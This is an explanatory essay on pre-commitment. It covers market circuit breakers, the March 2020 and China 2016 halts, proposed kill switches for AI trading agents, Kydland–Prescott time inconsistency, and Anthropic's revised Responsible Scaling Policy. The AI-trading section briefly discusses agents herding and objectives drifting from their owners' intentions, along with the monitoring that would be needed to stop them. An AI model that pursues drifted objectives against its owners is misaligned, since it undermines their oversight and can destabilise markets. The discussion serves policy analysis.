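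| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. During a halt, several exchanges still accept and cancel orders but block trades, which makes the halts hard gates. A 20% fall triggers a stop-out that lasts until the next day. Unlike a margin stop-out, a circuit breaker also stops traders who have not lost money.

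The measure restarts every day and ignores the day's peak. An index that rises 10% in the morning must then fall by about 15.5% to cause the first halt. An index that falls by 6.9% a day for five days in a row loses 30% without any halt.

Exchanges have changed the triggers several times. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point (4.54%) fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. Trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the fall reached 550 points, the trigger for closing the market for the day. Exchanges then switched from points to percentages. According to the SEC, the triggers before 2013 were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that exchanges moved to the S&P 500 because it had become a better measure of the whole market.

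The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), which contains the New York Stock Exchange's own account, gives the times:

| Date | Trading halted at | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

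The halts covered more than 9,000 shares and funds. The Chicago exchange that trades share-index futures heard about each halt on a conference call and then had to stop trading by hand, which took about a minute. Traders there exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

### How a halt can affect prices before it happens

In a 2017 draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang modelled how investors behave when they know that a fall will close the market. The figures here come from that draft. Hao Xing joined them as a co-author of the finished study.

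The model covers one trading day and one stock, which pays a dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend moves its expected value by about 3% on a typical day. Optimists, whose beliefs are correct, start with 90% of the wealth. Pessimists have the other 10% and expect the dividend to grow by 2 percentage points less over the day. If the price falls 5% from its opening level, the market closes until the dividend is paid.

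The argument then has four steps:

1. Without a circuit breaker, the optimists borrow to buy more stock and the pessimists sell short, meaning that they bet on a fall. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth, so it stays close to the optimists' valuation. By the draft's formula, the optimists begin the day with about three times their own wealth in the stock.
2. When the market closes, nobody can sell until the end of the day. An investor who has borrowed could lose everything in that time, and the investors in the model won't accept any chance of that. The optimists therefore sell until they have no debt.
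3. The pessimists have to end their bets on a fall and put all their own wealth into the stock. They will do this only at a price they consider fair, so the price drops to their valuation even though they have little of the wealth.
4. The optimists foresee this and start selling as the price approaches the trigger. The price therefore starts to fall faster before the market closes.

A quarter of the way through the day, the price can be up to 1.2% lower than it would be without the circuit breaker. On these figures, news that would otherwise lower the price by about 4% lowers it by 5% and closes the market. Volatility at the trigger reaches 6% a day, almost twice its level without the breaker. The effects are smaller later in the day, when a halt would lock investors in for less time.

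A rule that halts trading after a fall makes the market more likely to reach the trigger, which Chen and colleagues call a "magnet effect". A regulator who sets the trigger using prices from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often it will stop trading.

None of these investors is time-inconsistent, because they plan for the rule from the start. The agent in the one-bet example played safe to avoid a stop-out, which reduced the chance of one. An investor in a large market is too small to prevent a halt, so the best response is to sell, but a halt becomes more likely when many investors sell.

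The breaker has some benefits in the model. It makes daily price ranges above 6.5% less common, although it makes ranges between 4.5% and 6.5% more common. It also protects the pessimists, who lose money on average by trading on mistaken beliefs.

The main example depends heavily on the assumption that the price could fall by any amount while the market is closed. In another version in the draft, prices move in a limited number of steps, so the largest possible fall is known and optimists can keep some of their debt. The breaker still lowers prices and raises volatility in that version when optimists hold 30% or 60% of the wealth, but it can do the opposite when they hold 90%, as in the main example. The basic reason for selling early is convincing, but the model isn't enough to establish how large the effect is in real markets, or even that it always has the same direction.

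### Do traders really sell early?

The finished study tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a trigger, and that large falls became more likely than large rises. Volatility also rose faster near the trigger.

This fits the model, but volatility usually rises in a crash with or without a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the trigger is better evidence, though the market reached a trigger on only four days in those years.

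The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the opposite possibility, that traders hold back orders that might force a halt. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found something like this in the halts of March 2020. Traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their rules work.

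March 2020 is a poor test of early selling in the stock market itself. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. Before each of those three, S&P 500 futures had fallen 5% overnight, the most their rules allowed. Traders had a long time to sell shares before the halt only on 18 March, when prices began falling at about 10:45 a.m. and reached the trigger just over two hours later.

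Studies of price limits on individual Chinese shares also disagree. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets (2018)* found that prices tended to slow as they approached a limit, especially when falling. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash (2020)* interpreted order data as evidence of a magnet effect. A limit on one share leaves traders free to sell others, so neither result applies directly to a halt of the whole market.

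In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group (2021)*, exchanges and advisers from trading firms concluded that the American halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, told Vereckey that there had been no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts, and that the market would probably have been fine without them. The index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days but never reached the 13% trigger. The two views are compatible because nobody can observe what the index would have done if trading had continued.

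### Four trading days in China

China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a year of extreme price movements. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 5% trigger and then, seven minutes after trading resumed, the 7% trigger. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

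The Chinese triggers, at falls of 5% and 7%, were very close together. Suppose an index reaches its first trigger halfway through the day and then moves at random, with a volatility of 3% a day. Even if the rule changes nobody's behaviour, the chance that a 5% fall reaches 7% before the close is about 32%. The chance that a 7% fall reaches 13%, as the American rule requires for a second halt, is about 0.2%. A Chinese investor who could trade again after the first halt therefore had good reason to worry about being unable to sell until the next day.

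The spacing doesn't explain how fast the market fell. At a volatility of 3% a day, the chance of that further fall within seven minutes is about 1 in 30,000. At 6% a day, the model's volatility near the trigger, the chance is about 4%. Traders rushing to sell before the market closed could have caused such a jump in volatility, but so could bad news or sell orders that built up during the halt.

Hui Chen argues that regulators should set triggers according to a market's normal volatility, and that China needed wider ones than the United States. If a price moves randomly with a daily volatility of 3%, it will be down 5% at some point on about one day in eleven, but with a volatility of 1% this almost never happens. A 5% trigger would therefore often stop ordinary trading in a volatile market.

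Suspending the rule could have been consistent. If the regulator wanted a stable market throughout and the first week showed that the rule was making the market less stable, dropping it was like the bettor's decision to stop after three informative losses. But two days of trading are limited evidence, and the regulator had not announced in advance what would make it suspend the rule, so traders had to guess whether the rule would still apply the next day.

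Investors who expect the regulator to lift a halt have less reason to sell before it starts, which weakens the magnet effect. But they also have less reason to trust any later circuit breaker, including one with better triggers.

American exchanges have revised their rules too, but mostly between crises. They adopted the current triggers as a pilot in 2012 and set expiry dates that they could extend after a review. A task force studied the March 2020 halts for months and recommended changes only where it had found a specific fault. A review date set in advance lets a regulator learn from experience without surprising the people who planned around the rule. (AI developers who abandon promises to pause have other reasons as well.)

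### Circuit breakers for faulty AI models

The Bank of England is considering whether trading by AI agents will require new safeguards. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, where many traders act in the same way at once.

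In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents respond the same way to the same event, they could make a market crisis worse. The risk is greater if their objectives drift from those their owners intended.

She raised the possibility of safeguards "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse, but as a question for research rather than a proposed rule. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of agents lead to herding. They could also use this work to explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals.

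A price trigger would act late in such a crisis, because it stops trading only after the agents have caused a large fall. It also responds in the same way to a faulty model and to bad news. The S&P 500 fell in March 2020 because of a pandemic, but an identical fall caused by a software fault would have triggered the same halt.

An exchange could instead monitor how prices move as well as how far they have fallen. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a theoretical model that a trigger based on volatility reduces the magnet effect. Such a trigger could also halt trading before a large fall, but only after prices had started to move violently. To act earlier, a regulator would have to monitor the agents themselves.

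The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), published on 5 August, give some idea of the data this would require. The consortium's members come from finance, technology and universities, and their views are not Bank policy. They said some shared errors may become visible only when someone compares several firms. For unusual AI systems, they suggested identifying the type of failure, detecting it through observable signals, setting the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applying controls chosen in advance. They also suggested that firms could voluntarily report their systems' outputs, and that a standard format for incident reports would help firms learn from each other.

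A trigger based on agents' behaviour would need at least the following:

- A label on each order showing whether an AI agent placed it and which underlying model the agent uses.
- Orders and positions from many firms, available within seconds, since each firm can see only its own.
- A record of how similarly the agents behave on normal days.
- Evidence that separates a fault from a reasonable response to news.

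The last of these is probably the hardest to get. Suppose 50 firms each run an agent that sells in 10% of minutes, independently of the others. About five agents would sell in a typical minute, and 25 would almost never sell in the same one. If 40 sell at once, the cause is almost certainly common to them, but it could be a shared fault or news of a war. To find out which, the regulator could compare them with human traders and agents built on other models, or run the same information through a different model. But an agent can place thousands of orders before either check is finished.

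Such a trigger could also produce a magnet effect. An owner who expects a kill switch to trap an agent's positions has a reason to sell before the switch activates. A regulator could keep the exact trigger secret, but owners would then find it harder to plan for the trigger and to know whether the regulator was applying it consistently.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that monitoring agents as they run can't reduce the chance of an irreversible systemic event. They are economists in the Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, and their preliminary paper recommends limiting how many institutions depend on the same model. They reach their conclusion by assuming that no check can catch the irreversible action in time. That assumption doesn't fit some trading losses, because exchanges can cancel trades afterwards. American options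 exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts of March 2020 had begun.

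## AI developers' promises to pause

Several AI developers have promised to stop training or releasing new models under certain conditions. The developer usually sets the conditions, judges whether its own models have met them, and can change them later. Such a promise is a form of pre-commitment, and it works only if other people expect the developer to keep it.

### Houses on a flood plain

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott explained why even a well-meaning government may be unable to make such a promise believable. In their example, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, so the government says it will never build flood defences there. But if houses do go up, defences become worth building.

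Suppose living on the plain is worth 10 more to the owners than living elsewhere. Defences would cost the public 15, and floods would do 30 of damage to undefended houses. The total for society is then:

| | No defences | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| No houses | 0 | −15 |
| Houses | −20 | −5 |

If people believe the government's promise not to build defences, nobody builds a house, because an owner without defences would lose 20. But once houses stand, defences raise the total from −20 to −5, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build, because they would gain 10 and the public would pay for the defences. Society ends up with −5 instead of 0.

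The government learns nothing new and its aims never change. If everyone believed its plan, nobody would build, and the plan would remain the best choice. It stops being the best choice only once houses have been built, which it was meant to prevent. A credible rule must still be the best choice in that case, because people decide whether to build by predicting what the government would do if they did.

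Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available when the government makes it, given that later decisions will follow the same principle. This is how a sophisticated agent plans, and here it produces the −5. This happens because, by the time the government decides about the defences, its decision can no longer affect whether people build. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government isn't short-sighted.

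A rule that its maker can change is credible if changing it would leave the maker worse off than keeping it. In the example, keeping the rule after people have built costs the government 15, so a penalty of more than 15 for building defences would make the rule credible. The government would never pay the penalty, because people would not build in the first place. Damage to a rule-maker's reputation can act as a penalty, but only if the rule-maker has a reputation to lose. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that people who have seen earlier bailouts may treat a promise of no more bailouts as cheap talk.

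The alternative is to give the decision to someone else. Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building on a flood plain. The economist Henderson cites the American constitution, which independent courts enforce. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to the same research. A drawback of strict rules is that a government that can never help flood victims can't help even those whose river had rarely flooded before.

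### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those requirements.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was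 about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but says of the stronger industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will also publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

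Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It currently defines these models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
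| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

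The last row follows from the other three and could easily apply in a close race. Uncertainty also favours carrying on, because the first two promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

### Whether one developer's pause lowers the risk

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

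Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe over some period and a rival's carry 3%. If Anthropic pauses and the rival doesn't change, the total falls from about 4% to 3%. Pausing increases the total only if it raises the rival's risk by more than 1 percentage point, perhaps because researchers and customers move to the rival. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect. If Anthropic's models carried a 10% risk, pausing would have to raise the rival's risk by more than 10 points to increase the total, so this part of the argument gets weaker as Anthropic's models get more dangerous.

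The argument is more convincing when a rival already offers the same dangerous capability, because Anthropic's model then adds little to the risk. The 2024 exception covered that case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now also willing to reach dangerous thresholds first.

Anthropic had other reasons too. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. The thresholds were also hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful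 models are usually available by the time such a study ends. A drawdown limit is much easier to apply because anyone with the accounts can calculate the loss.

Some of the requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A promise to pause until one company could provide that security on its own might have meant pausing for years.

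### Changing a policy and breaking a promise

Oliver Habryka, one of the main critics, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. He also thinks Anthropic can't call something a firm commitment while it is still trying out different commitments. thezvi says there are now only statements of intent.

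Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company follows whatever policy it has published, and that people should criticise it loudly if it doesn't. On this view, Anthropic would have broken its word by training a model that the policy in force at the time prohibited, but not by openly revising the policy before any such model existed. Thomas accepted, however, that in 2023 and 2024 much of the policy's text and many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, which he called poor judgement.

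Williams and Freund were initially unhappy with the change but came to think that dropping the promise and explaining why was better than either alternative. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the exception, which would have encouraged the company to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

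Thomas's reply shows that Anthropic didn't violate its policy, but not that such a policy can do what people wanted from a promise to pause. Similarly, a government doesn't violate its policy if it openly repeals its ban on flood defences once people have built houses. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to represent the public's long-term interests. All of them are part of Anthropic's own governance, and a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. The change to version 3.0 was slower, since staff were discussing something like it by January 2025. But outsiders had no guaranteed notice, much like investors when China's regulator suspended its circuit breaker in 2016.

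Whether the change was time-inconsistent depends partly on what Anthropic learned. Acting on new information can be consistent with the original plan, as it was for the bettor who stopped after three informative losses. Anthropic says it learned that governments were acting slowly and that its thresholds were hard to apply. However, the first policy, in 2023, already included an exception for the danger that a reckless rival would press ahead. The promise also brought some of its benefits early. Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Dropping it in 2026 couldn't undo their decisions to join, just as building flood defences can't change where people have already built. Anthropic probably changed its policy partly because of new information and partly because the downsides of pausing were getting closer.

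### What a promise to pause is for

A promise to pause can change what a developer does before any pause. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous requests and answers because its policy required them for more capable models, and it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. Version 3.0 of the policy relies instead on public goals, and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. thezvi doubts that missing a goal would look bad enough to create the same incentive.

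A pause could also warn other people. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They expect a weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a related concern, quoted by thezvi, that without fixed thresholds danger may grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

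A developer may stop without having promised to. If an accident makes carrying on look dangerous or exposes the company to lawsuits, stopping may be the best choice at the time, which is what Kydland and Prescott's definition of consistency requires. A promise matters when the developer would otherwise prefer to carry on. Pauses decided case by case are hard for others to rely on, because a rival can't tell which event would lead to the next one. Version 3.0 leaves some of this uncertainty. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep even the promises that don't depend on its competitors.

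### Auditors, laws and agreements

An outside auditor could help most by deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers a pause, because the developer could then no longer avoid pausing by declining to say that it had. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives outsiders a smaller role. Anthropic must seek an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge the results. Williams and Freund say the company will otherwise be "grading its own homework".

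On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Such evaluators could tell the public that a developer had crossed a threshold or weakened a policy. This would make breaking a promise more embarrassing, but the developer could still break it unless the evaluators had the power to stop its work.

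Laws can give someone the power to hold AI developers to a promise to pause, but those passed so far mostly concern transparency. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A law that makes a company follow its own framework but lets it rewrite the framework at will prevents the company from quietly ignoring a promise to pause, but not from removing it. A stronger law would itself set the threshold for pausing, or require a regulator's consent and a period of notice before a developer weakened its rules. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should press harder for regulation, since Anthropic itself argues that companies can't solve the problem alone.

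An agreement among developers would deal with that problem more directly. Suppose two developers each value the possible outcomes like this:

| | The other pauses | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Carry on | 4 | 2 |

Both developers would rather pause together than race, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. If a developer expects the other to pause, a penalty of more than 1 for carrying on makes pausing the better choice. If it expects the other to carry on, the penalty has to be more than 2. With a penalty of 1.5, each therefore pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and monitoring can provide that trust. A promise that depends on competitors, such as the one in the second row of Anthropic's table, works similarly. It can support a joint pause if all the developers can check on each other, but a single holdout is enough to release Anthropic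 from it.

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but these are separate policies, not a joint agreement. They worry that some companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

### A speed limit the regulator would keep

A regulator can also avoid the flood-plain problem by choosing a rule that it will still want to apply later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for such a rule in a model with one regulator and one firm. The firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and can't reverse the decision. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is good or bad. The firm and the regulator learn more as the technology is scaled up and as time passes, and the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm also gives more weight to gains, or less to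 harms, than society does.

The regulator could tax the firm, but Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap that changes as the regulator learns:

charge at time t = 0 if the technology's level is at or below the cap, and infinite if it is above

To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. Suppose level 1 is worth 1 to society if the technology is good and −2 if it is bad, while level 2 is worth 2 or −6. Leaving aside the value of waiting, the averages are:

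| Regulator's confidence that the technology is good | Level 1 | Level 2 | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0, or 1 if the firm is already there |
| 70% | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 |

A firm that counts only half of any harm would choose level 2 at 70% confidence, because it values level 2 at 0.5 and level 1 at 0.4, but the cap stops it at level 1. If the firm privately learns that the technology is probably bad, it may stay at level 0. Society should want that too, since even a firm that discounts the harms wants to hold back. The drawback is that the cap also restricts a firm that has privately learned that the technology is almost certainly good, because the regulator can't distinguish that firm from one that is ignoring the harms.

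Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however it weighs gains against harms within the model's assumptions. They then test whether the regulator would want to replace the rule later, after any possible history, including those the rule was meant to prevent. A rule is "dominated", and fails the test, if after some history another rule would do at least as well for every kind of firm the regulator still thinks possible, and better for some.

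A rule can fail the test in several ways. A firm might speed up or slow down to influence the next rule. The regulator might learn that the firm is not the kind that justified the original rule, or might lose its reason to enforce the rule once the technology has advanced, as the government did once houses stood on the plain. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule that both passes the test and gives the best worst-case guarantee. A rule that charged firms less as they approached the cap could give the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better by removing the incentive to get closer.

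The cap lasts because it always matches what the regulator would choose with its current information. Anthropic's 2023 promise, by contrast, could have required the company to pause when it no longer thought a pause would help.

The result gives less reason to think that a real regulator could run such a system. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can measure the technology's level and impose a penalty that no firm would accept, and that its aims never change, even after lobbying or elections. Because their model has only one firm, it doesn't address Anthropic's worry about competitors beyond the regulator's reach. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.
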